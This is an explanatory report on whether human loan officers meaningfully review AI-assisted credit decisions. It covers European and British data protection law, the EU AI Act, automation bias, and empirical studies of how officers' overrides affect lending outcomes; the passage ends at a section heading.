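# Human Review of AI Credit Decisions: Do Explanation and Appeal Make It Meaningful?

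## How an AI-assisted credit decision is made and where people enter it

Banks and other lenders use software to judge whether loan applicants are likely to repay. The software checks an applicant's finances against a set of rules or the records of past borrowers and produces a recommendation to lend or refuse. A loan officer may then confirm or change that recommendation. Lawmakers often rely on the officer to catch the software's mistakes. People tend to call all such software AI, from if-then rules that a bank's managers write to machine learning, in which an algorithm works out its own formula from data on past loans.

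Views differ on whether the officer improves decisions. On one view, the officer is a real check who knows things about the applicant that the software has no record of and has the power to act on them. On the other, the officer is a token presence who signs whatever appears on the screen. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, counts human involvement as meaningful only if it is active and improves decisions, rather than being a formality or a "symbolic gesture". Review is therefore meaningful when the reviewer can change the outcome, weighs the case, and changes the outcome when there is reason to. It is token when the reviewer in practice lacks the authority, information, time or incentive to do so. European data protection law has its own test for telling the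 two apart.

A case from outside lending suggests that human review may reduce errors and still be a weak safeguard. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system, MIDAS, that accused some people of benefit fraud without any human involvement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) recount in *Humans in the Loop* that an audit later found 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to the reviewers.

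### From the application form to the decision

A person who wants to borrow €10,000 for a car fills in a form, online or with an adviser at a branch, and states her income, rent, job and debts. If the form has no field for a fact about her, it stays out of the file unless someone adds it by hand.

The lender then obtains a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people pay their bills and debts. In Germany this is usually the Schufa. Bureaus receive their data from banks, mobile phone companies and other firms, and the score reflects factors such as missed payments and the number of credit cards and outstanding loans. The lender adds its own information, which includes the applicant's salary payments and account history if she already banks there.

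The lender's own model combines all this into a model score, which estimates how likely she is to fail to repay. (Some bureau scores run the other way, so a high number means a safer borrower.) The model may be a simple points table that adds points for a steady job and subtracts them for a missed payment, or a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs.

The lender turns a score into a decision by using a cut-off, the score at which its rules switch from approval to referral or refusal. Managers choose the cut-off, largely on commercial grounds. Suppose the lender earns €600 when a borrower repays a car loan and loses €6,000 when she defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the expected profit is 600(1 − *p*) − 6,000*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 600/6,600, or about 9 percent. This lender would refuse every applicant whose probability of default is above 9 percent,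 even though roughly nine in ten of those just above that level would repay in full.

A small error in a score near the approval cutoff can change the outcome, so a lender may leave a band of scores undecided and send those applications to an officer for individual judgment, which is called a referral. An override occurs when an officer's decision differs from the model's recommendation. Evidence from actual lending is needed to determine how often officers override the model and whether they are right to do so.

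### Green, yellow and red at German banks

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow et al., 2025) maps this process for German consumer loans of up to about a million euros. The researchers, most of whom work at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, began with desk research. They then held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research, consumer groups and other organisations, followed by 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers, and representatives of the credit bureau Schufa and the financial supervisor BaFin. The researchers corrected their diagram of who does what after each round.

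The interviewees described the system's output as a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should refuse it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the front desk refers the case to a risk analyst, who considers further information and decides largely independently of the system.

*Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a longer German report on the same research, describes very different roles for front-desk staff and risk analysts. Front-desk staff have in effect no discretion when the result is a clear green or red. On a yellow, they can add a recommendation, but it does not bind the analyst. They can look up the applicant's score, which the screen does not show by default, but they seldom do. The risk analyst sees the rating together with everything else the bank has on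 the applicant, may disregard the rating, and typically decides one or two cases a day. Someone at the bank takes a second look at a red application only if the front desk spots an exception or the customer expressly asks.

The study describes two exceptions. In the first, parents on parental leave wanted to finance a home. Their adviser thought the bank could not do it until a caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. The second concerned a couple in which the man had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension was to start in exactly ten months, and a person reading about his situation could see that the severance pay would cover the gap. The rating system had no way to take this into account, and its data showed him with no income.

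These are good examples of an officer acting as a real check, but they are weak evidence. Both come from the same adviser at one bank, and in the severance case he does not say how the bank decided. He also reported hearing colleagues in the credit department turn against a sound customer because another client in the same line of business had once defaulted. A financial researcher recalled a bank's representative saying it would refuse even a consumer loan that looked fine on paper if the employee had a bad gut feeling. Officers' discretion can evidently hurt applicants as well as help them. Züger and colleagues caution that they saw only a small part of the industry, and interviews cannot show how often any of this happens.

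The severance case also shows a gap in the traffic-light system. Züger and colleagues recommend the yellow light as a model for other fields because it brings in a person when the system's assessment is uncertain. But yellow marks only unclear results, and an unusual applicant, such as a man with no recorded income, can still get a clear red. This is an example in lending of what the EDPS lists as a common mistake about human oversight, the belief that automated systems will hand atypical cases to people.

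### Rules or machine learning

The systems the interviewees described were rule-based and did not use machine learning. Managers at the banks said so explicitly, while some of the staff who worked with the recommendations every day called the system AI. The researchers did their fieldwork between May and September 2024, according to the project page for HIIG's *Human in the Loop*, so the finding describes German practice in 2024 as these experts knew it.

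Other European banks had gone further. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 banks between May and August 2025. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB, 2025) reports that ten of them used AI for credit scoring. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) adds that they mainly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of branching questions, and that no bank let its models continue learning after deployment. The ECB chose the 13 banks because they had reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection, so the workshop figure overstates how common AI credit scoring is among large banks. The ten made up about two thirds of all the large banks that reported AI credit scoring in live use, which implies that only about fifteen of the roughly 110 banks under ECB supervision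 had reported it.

Banks told the ECB that AI supported human decisions, except for small retail loans, which some banks automate. At some banks, the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked, which is a clear example of token presence. The ECB did not check what the banks reported, but this admission deserves some weight because a bank has little reason to make its own human review sound weaker than it is.

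### What strengthens or weakens an officer

Züger and colleagues listed factors that influence officers' decisions, which they inferred from what the experts told them without measuring the effects. In their list, personal contact with the applicant applies only to front-desk officers, and latitude to decide applies only to risk analysts. The front-desk officer is therefore most likely to hear about the severance pay but cannot act on it, while the risk analyst can act but depends on someone passing the information on. This worked in the parental-leave case because an adviser raised the matter and a caseworker was willing to depart from the standard process.

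Incentives also affect how officers decide. An officer whose bonus depends on the volume of loans will take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. Fear of blame for a single wrong decision may lead an officer to study a file for longer, but it may also make her less willing to depart from the recommendation. As Züger and colleagues point out, a bank can check for defaults only among the loans it has granted. An officer who wrongly overrides a red recommendation therefore has a bad loan recorded under her name, while the bank never finds out if she wrongly confirms one.

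HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) also warns that staff who do not understand how the system produces its recommendations may accept them uncritically or doubt them too much. Long experience helps an analyst know where to look in a file, but it can also harden into habit.

### What the officer is there for

Much of the disagreement about officers comes from vagueness about their job. Crootof and colleagues, American legal scholars, complain that policymakers who put a human into an automated process rarely state what they want that human to do. They distinguish nine possible roles. A person may correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or bear responsibility. A person may also slow the process down, keep a job in human hands, help customers deal with the system, or serve as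 a "stand-in" whose presence shows that someone has done something about the risks of automation. One officer can fill several of these roles. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in automated processes are currently stand-ins.

For lending, Züger and colleagues propose a tenth role, which is to handle special cases that the system cannot process. They would also widen the breakdown role to include yellow cases, which the system hands over to a person even though it has not malfunctioned.

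An officer whose role is to take responsibility may be blamed for outcomes she could not affect. Crootof and colleagues accept that she can fairly answer for a decision if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Without these she is a "liability sponge", a phrase they take from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang. An adviser at a German front desk who has to follow a red light and does not normally see the score behind it lacks at least the power and the information.

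### Automation bias

An officer with full power to intervene may still fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, even though their own instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made that mistake.

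Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, a person does not consult contrary evidence that is within easy reach, as when an officer confirms a red rating without opening the attached payslip. In the strong form, the person sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. For example, the officer opens the payslip, notices that the income is twice what the form states, and still refuses the application because she assumes the system knows better. The bias can also lead an officer to miss a problem because the system gave no warning. People also make the opposite error of rejecting good automated advice after seeing a system make a mistake, a tendency known as algorithm aversion.

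Under this definition, an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that stem from an unreasonable workload. Both limits are useful for judging lenders. If the severance pay is missing from the file, an officer who refuses the loan is uninformed rather than biased, and training her to be more sceptical of the software will not help. The applicant is refused either way. The EDPS uses researcher Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person formally decides but the system's recommendation shapes the decision.

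### An invented lender, and what counts as a flawed refusal

To see where an officer could make a difference, suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and uses the traffic light as the German banks do.

| Recommendation | Applications a month | Who examines the file | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 6,000 | Nobody in any depth | Approval |
| Yellow | 1,000 | An officer, after referral | Approval or refusal |
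| Red | 3,000 | Nobody, unless staff or the applicant object | Refusal |

Of the 3,000 red applications, 300 are flawed refusals, meaning they would have been approved if the data had been correct and no relevant fact had been left out. If the severance case had ended in a refusal, it would probably have been flawed because of a missing fact. Wrong data can come from a mistake on the form or from the credit bureau. A lawyer whom Züger and colleagues interviewed blamed outdated entries and certain firms that supply the Schufa with faulty records.

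If the data on the other 2,700 refused applicants are correct and their average probability of default is 20 percent, about 540 of them would have defaulted and 2,160 would have repaid in full. The lender refused those 2,160 even though it scored their risk correctly. Nobody can tell in advance which applicants would repay, and because they never get the loan, nobody can find out afterwards either. To refuse fewer good borrowers, the lender needs a better model or a more generous cut-off, since reading the same facts more carefully would not identify them.

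An officer, by contrast, can find a flawed refusal the day she reviews it. She corrects the file, applies the lender's own rules again and sees whether the answer changes. The refusal can be flawed even if the applicant would not have repaid. If the corrected scores of the 300 average a 5 percent chance of default, about 15 of them would default, but their refusals were still flawed. The definition leaves out one serious wrong, a refusal that applies a discriminatory rule to accurate data. Officers can seldom detect this from a single file, because the pattern emerges only across many.

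All 300 flawed refusals are among the red files, so if this lender's officers read only the yellow files, they will catch none of them, even with perfect judgment. At a German risk analyst's pace of one or two cases a day, the 1,000 yellow files already need between 25 and 50 officers, and the 3,000 red files would need another 75 to 150. At ten minutes a file, the red files would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. Ten minutes may be enough to compare a payslip with the income on a form, but the officer will not learn of a pension that starts in ten months unless somebody asks the applicant.

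## What makes human review count as meaningful

The hypothetical lender refuses 3,000 people a month without anyone opening their files. European data protection law allows this only under certain conditions, which a lender can avoid by having a person take a real part in each decision. Lenders therefore have a legal reason to claim that officers review refusals, and regulators and courts have to determine whether that is true.

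### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on the use of personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal consequences for them or affect them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still decide by software alone when necessary for a contract with the applicant, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the applicant has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

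Whether Article 22 covers a credit decision depends largely on the word "solely". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts how the EU's data protection authorities interpreted it in guidelines they adopted in 2017. Under the guidelines, only meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, so rubber-stamping every score is not enough. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it binds a lender even if no applicant invokes it.

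### The nominal human and the SCHUFA judgment

A lender can get around such a rule by having an employee click "confirm" before the refusal letter goes out, then declaring that a person made the decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes a general version of this objection. It surveys 41 policy documents, more than half of them passed or proposed laws, and argues that they assume without evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people cannot, the requirement does harm, because it creates a false sense of security about faulty systems and lets agencies blame junior staff. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The survey concerns government, but the objection is stronger for a lender, which also escapes Article 22 if a regulator accepts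 its nominal reviewer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, gave a partial answer in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from Schufa, the German credit bureau. She asked Schufa to give her its data on her and delete entries she said were wrong. Schufa told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that its clients made the actual decisions.

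If the Schufa was right, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because the bureau would not have to explain a decision it had not taken and the lender generally does not know how the bureau arrives at a score. The CJEU avoided this result by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the score itself, a calculated probability that someone will repay. The Schufa produced the score automatically, and the score affected OQ because, as the German court had found, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a bureau's score in this way, the bureau has already taken an automated decision, which is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

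This closes one version of the loophole. Nobody at the bureau considers the individual applicant, so a bank employee cannot turn the score into a human decision by clicking "confirm" afterwards. The CJEU gave the risk of circumvention as one of its reasons and also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition.

The judgment leaves much open, however. The "almost all cases" finding came from the German court, and the CJEU did not set a threshold, so it is unclear whether a lender that refuses 70 percent of low scorers draws strongly on the score. Many lenders also feed the bureau's score into their own model, and a bank that gives the score modest weight can plausibly say that it does not draw strongly on it. The refusal signal from the bank's own model is then most likely to count as an automated decision, and it matters again whether the bank's officer really reviews the case. The broad reading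 of "decision" could well cover a bank's internal model score too, but the CJEU's argument about circumvention concerned a bureau and a lender that were separate firms.

### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since relaxed it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

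British lenders can now refuse people automatically without relying on one of the three EU exceptions, unless they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Whether human review counts as meaningful therefore matters less in Britain than in the EU, where a lender whose reviewers turn out to be token may have no lawful basis for the decision. A British lender in the same position has to provide these safeguards.

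The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains how it would apply the test in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO expects this review for every decision about a person, before the decision takes effect, and wants a record of what the reviewer did.

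Under the draft, designing the system also does not count as human review, because it happens long before anyone applies. Entering the data does not count either. An adviser at a German branch who types in an applicant's details and reads out a red result would not be providing meaningful review, even though the applicant has been talking to a person throughout. Spot checks are not enough, because if officers at the invented lender read 100 of the 3,000 red files, the other 2,900 refusals are still solely automated.

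An appeal does not make up for a lack of human review in the original decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO says this decision lacks meaningful human involvement. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the British public sector, draws the underlying distinction between human review as a factor in whether a decision is solely automated and human review as a duty that organisations owe under data protection law.

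The guidance could still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a consultation draft that will feed into a statutory code, and in November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

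### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, adds duties about how firms build and supervise a system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, the deployer, here the lender, must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. (The full division of duties between provider and deployer matters mainly for liability.)

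Neither article requires a lender to have someone read each refusal. A lender could have a trained team monitor the model's error rates and suspend it when they rise. It could then fairly claim to be overseeing the system, even though every refusal would still be solely automated under the GDPR. The AI Act may also not apply to some lenders, because its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, which is how experts described the software at German banks in 2024. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion.

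The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives this date for all the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and the National Law Review confirms that these include credit assessment. Under the Act's 2024 text, a system already in use when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a lender with an old model could have longer to comply.

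Lawmakers said the delay was partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The European Union also weakened a general duty on firms. They previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

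### The United States

US federal law does not generally require a person to review a consumer credit decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute errors in her credit file. A lender can meet its duties under both laws with software, without anyone checking individual cases.

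Mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration are a narrow exception. When the agency's automated scorecard returns "refer" instead of "accept", the lender must have an underwriter assess the application manually. This resembles the yellow light at German banks, except that it comes from a government insurer's rules.

California will go further than federal law. Its rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027, as Rijo notes. But the state's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of what lenders hold on loan applicants.

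### The Uber fine

The largest recent penalty for automated decisions involved ride-hailing rather than credit. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers' accounts after flagging suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers could not earn money on the platform while blocked.

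The fine against Uber shows that a regulator will severely punish the absence of review, but it does not help to identify token review. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case, the Dutch authority based its finding on the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority therefore did not need to decide how much intervention would have been enough. An Uber spokesperson quoted in Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* said that the company would appeal and that its policies include human reviews.

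An earlier Dutch case against Uber is closer to the problem of the nominal officer. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the case of drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their part little more than symbolic and applied Article 22. A court can therefore examine a company's claim that a person made the decision.

### Six conditions

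The European and British rules cover most of what a reviewer needs, but none gives a complete list. The table sets out six conditions and how far the rules support each.

| Condition | What the officer needs | Basis in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The power to change the outcome of the file in front of her | EU guidelines, ICO draft, AI Act |
| Competence | Knowledge of lending and of what the model can and cannot take into account | EU guidelines, ICO draft, AI Act |
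| Information | The data behind the recommendation, and a way to learn what is missing | EU guidelines and ICO draft, mainly for existing data |
| Time | Long enough to examine the file before the decision takes effect | ICO draft on timing; no minimum number of minutes |
| Independence | A view of her own, and no penalty for disagreeing with the model | Only indirectly, through the AI Act's mention of automation bias |
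| Effect on outcomes | Decisions that change when there is reason to change them | ICO draft; the SCHUFA judgment looks at how closely refusals follow scores |

Authority is hard to judge when an officer cannot approve a loan but can pass the file to someone who can. The German adviser who raised the case of the parents on parental leave was in roughly this position, and a caseworker then let him process the application manually. When such an officer passes a file on, the two people together can provide meaningful review, but the files she doesn't pass on are seen only by someone with no power to approve them. The arrangement works only if she may pass on any red file she has doubts about and the second person has time to review them all.

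Even a loan officer with twenty years' experience cannot competently weigh a model's score against the rest of the file unless she knows what the score covers. Suppose she sees two missed payments on a file with a borderline score and refuses the loan because of them. If the score already reflects the missed payments, she has counted them twice. She may still be able to spot a wrong income figure without knowing what goes into the model.

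A reviewer can have all the information the legal standard requires and still not have enough. An officer who sees all the data the model used, and nothing else, meets the ICO's criterion about the data and factors behind the decision. She may notice that an income of €400 a month looks like a typing error, but she cannot discover a missing fact, such as the severance pay in the German case, because the refusal looks the same on her screen as a sound one.

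### Under six minutes a file

Suppose the invented lender has two officers review every red file, and each works 147 hours a month. Together they have 294 hours for 3,000 refusals, or about 5.9 minutes a file if they do nothing else. In that time, an officer has to open the file, read it, check the documents, decide, and write down the reasons.

At half an hour each, the 3,000 files would take 1,500 hours, the work of about ten officers. At that pace, two officers would review 588 files, roughly a fifth, and the other 2,412 applicants would have no human review.

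A lender could instead screen every file briefly and review only some at length. Two minutes on each file would take the two officers 100 hours, leaving 194 hours for 388 half-hour reviews. That would cover all 300 flawed refusals if the screening identified every one of them with no more than 88 false alarms. Screening might catch wrong data when a payslip contradicts the form, but it would not catch missing facts, which no amount of time with the file would reveal. The lender would also have to persuade a regulator that a two-minute look was meaningful review for the 2,612 applicants who got nothing more.

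No rule sets a minimum review time per file, and a fixed minimum would make little sense because some files take a minute to settle. But if a lender discloses its reviewers' hours and its number of refusals, dividing the first by the second gives the average time per file. A lender that claims full individual review but averages under six minutes a file should have to explain what its officers do in that time.

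### Independence, and the officer who always agrees

Reviewers can lose their independence even if nobody gives an improper order. A manager might, for example, require a written justification when an officer overrides the model but not when the officer confirms a refusal. The manager may have a good reason, because unexplained overrides can hide prejudice or gut feeling. But if the justification takes 15 minutes and the officer has 5.9 minutes per file, each override takes up the time for about two and a half files. The officer still has the formal authority to override the model, but the extra work consistently discourages her from using it. Requiring a short reason for both overrides and confirmed refusals would preserve the check on prejudice and remove most of the pressure to agree with the model.

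The hardest case is an officer who has authority, training, information and time, reads every file carefully, and always agrees with the model. Her record alone does not show whether her review is meaningful, because agreeing every time was correct if the model made no mistakes in those files.

We can interpret her record only if we know how common flawed refusals are. At the invented lender, one red file in ten is flawed. The chance that 50 randomly chosen red files contain no flawed refusal is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about one in 200, so an officer who confirms all 50 has almost certainly missed at least one, however carefully she reads. If only one red file in a hundred were flawed, the chance of a clean batch would be about 60 percent, and we could infer very little from the same record. A separate estimate of the error rate is needed before a lender can cite its officers' high agreement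 rate as proof of a good model, or a critic can cite it as proof of token review.

The legal tests could also give different answers about her. Under the ICO's draft, her review would probably count as meaningful involvement, since most of the criteria concern what she is able to do and whether she does it for each file. The CJEU looked instead at how closely refusals followed low scores. If the lender's model is little more than a bureau's score with a cut-off, the fact that she always agrees with it is evidence that the lender draws strongly on that score. The bureau's score may then be an automated decision, even though she reads the files.

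A high number of overrides doesn't prove that review is meaningful either. An officer who found all 300 flawed refusals would overturn 300 of the 3,000 decisions. An officer who overturned one decision in ten at random would also overturn about 300, but only about 30 of those would be flawed refusals.

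## What loan officers do with a model's recommendation

To judge whether officers' overrides improve decisions, we need to know how the loans turned out. The most detailed evidence comes from a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms the company's officers set in 2024 with those its model had recommended for the same borrowers.

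The company's loan officers decided alone until 2020, and its model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers from other lenders and let them make the final decision. One reason was a new 24 percent cap on its interest rates, which limited how far the model could offset a high risk by charging more. The company also wanted to win more small firms whose prospects are hard to judge from data.

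The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or denial, and it proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term even when it recommends denial. The company then assigns the file at random to an officer, who spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the front-desk employee who took the application. The officer decides and has to write down the reasons. Officers approved an average of about 790 loans each in the year, or roughly three per working day. The officer both meets applicants and has the power to approve loans, roles that German banks divide between the front desk and the risk analyst.

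The officers often overrode the model, which had recommended denial for about 61 percent of the loans they approved. They also granted larger credit lines than the model recommended (161,846 yuan on average instead of 126,947), at lower interest rates (14.5 percent instead of 18.2) and for longer terms (25 months instead of 17).

The 61 percent is a share of approvals, so it is not an override rate. The company keeps no records of refused applications, so nobody can tell whether officers overturned half of the model's denials or one in twenty. The company's wish to grow may also partly explain the figure.

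### A small average and a wide spread

To value the officers' changes, Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the company would have earned by following the model. In one example, the model recommended a credit line of ¥100,000 at 15.8 percent and the officer granted ¥200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew ¥100,000, on which the company earned ¥5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the credit line, the borrower would have drawn half as much and the company would have earned ¥3,491. The officer's contribution is the difference, ¥2,442, or 2.44 percent of the amount drawn. If the model had recommended denial, they assume the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate.

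By this measure, the officers added an average of 0.2 percent of the amount lent, with a median just below that. They raised the profit on 57 percent of the loans and lowered it on 43 percent. Even after the researchers trimmed the extremes, the worst decisions lost about 24 percent of the amount lent, while the best gained about 11 percent.

In a December 2025 draft of the same paper, the average was about minus 0.5 percent, the median was near zero, and the share of helpful decisions was 52 percent. Because the average changed sign between drafts, it only weakly supports any claim that officers make or lose money overall. In both versions, the effect varies greatly from loan to loan.

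A deeper problem with the estimate is its assumption that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the model's. This was the main objection the accounting scholar Miao Liu (2026) raised in a conference discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower then cannot keep up the payments, the calculation counts the model's smaller loan as a default too, which hides much of the harm the officer did. Chen and colleagues obtained broadly similar results when they looked only at loans that did not default, but that check leaves out the cases Liu is worried about.

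### What a conversation adds

Officers can gather soft information, meaning knowledge about a borrower that is hard to turn into numbers and usually comes from personal contact. Chen and colleagues looked for it in the officers' written reasons. One officer noted that a client had a lawsuit pending but was the plaintiff. Another explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now complete. As with the severance pay in the German case, the data look bad without an explanation.

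Officers added more value on loans where they had recorded this kind of information. The gain was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of the amount lent, which is modest given that contributions typically vary by about six points. Liu suspects that even this estimate is too high, because the sample contains only approved loans and so omits applicants whom officers wrongly rejected despite hearing equally good news about them.

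Officers seem to have no such advantage with hard information, the figures and records a computer can read. In an earlier study of small-business lending, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2020), Liu isolated the part of officers' decisions that rested on recorded data and found that a machine-learning model used that data substantially better than the officers did.

### Ties, targets and fatigue

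The circumstances officers work in also affected the value of their decisions. The table gives results from Chen and colleagues for all of 2024 and for each half of the year. Each figure is officers' contribution on loans of that kind minus their contribution on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent. Figures in italics are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Kind of loan | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
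|---|---|---|---|
| Officer noted the firm's business prospects | +0.22 | *+0.02* | +0.47 |
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 | *+0.20* | +0.79 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | *+0.15* |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | *−0.31* |
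| Front-desk employee works in a remote region | −0.60 | −0.88 | *−0.20* |
| Officer was behind colleagues' pace of approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −0.23 | *0.00* | −0.60 |
| Officer approved the loan around a public holiday | −0.39 | *−0.22* | −0.85 |

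Officers were apparently too generous to people from their own province. They also did worse when the front-desk employee worked far away and was harder to supervise. A large screen in the meeting room showed each officer's progress in real time, which put pressure on them to approve loans. Officers who had fallen behind added less value, as did those working at the busiest hours or around holidays, which Chen and colleagues attributed to mental fatigue.

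The researchers read two other measures as signs of algorithm aversion, on weaker evidence. They reason that the model is especially good at assessing borrowers with several loans, so an officer who changes its terms in these cases must distrust it. An earlier draft treated the same measure as a sign that the application was complex, which seems at least as plausible. The other sign is that an officer asks to see a business licence or bank statement that the model has already processed, but an officer looking for wrong data has to do the same. The effect also can't be distinguished from chance once the researchers account for the other factors.

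### A new way of judging officers

Until mid-2024 the company had no formal policy for evaluating its officers and did not explicitly consider the quality of their loans. From 1 July it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on her loans from the previous 12 months.

Soft information about family support and business prospects then became more valuable, and the losses on loans to people from the officer's own province shrank enough that they could be due to chance. But being behind colleagues did more harm than before, and fatigue at peak hours, which had made no difference in the first half of the year, now reduced the officers' contribution. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers found decisions more tiring once quality mattered.

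The new policy may not be the only cause of the change. No comparison group of officers stayed under the old rules, and at around the same time the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that seeks out customers. That separation alone could have made officers less lenient.

### More discretion for suppliers

With a randomised trial, researchers don't have to guess what the model's recommendations would have earned. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a trial with 428 firms that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. All the firms subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores each customer and recommends a credit line. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the firms a slider for moving the recommended credit line up or down. The other firms saw only the model's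 figure, though many could still depart from it within limits set by their managers.

Firms with the slider moved further from the recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and they shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Even so, payment defaults over the next two months fell by 13 percent more in their portfolios than in the other firms', and their customers' debts became less likely to end up with a collection agency. The firms had evidently found customers whom the model had scored too low.

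Most of the benefit came from customers that were private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The extra discretion made no detectable difference with publicly listed customers or with private companies that were on social media. It made payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. But orders rose much more at the firms with the slider than at the others, so those firms may have accepted some late payment to win sales.

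These results are better evidence about cause and effect than the Chinese figures, but they are less directly relevant to consumer lending. A supplier who deals with a customer every month learns things that a bank officer reading a stranger's application does not. Two months is also a short time to judge credit. The paper discloses that Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Taking the officer out

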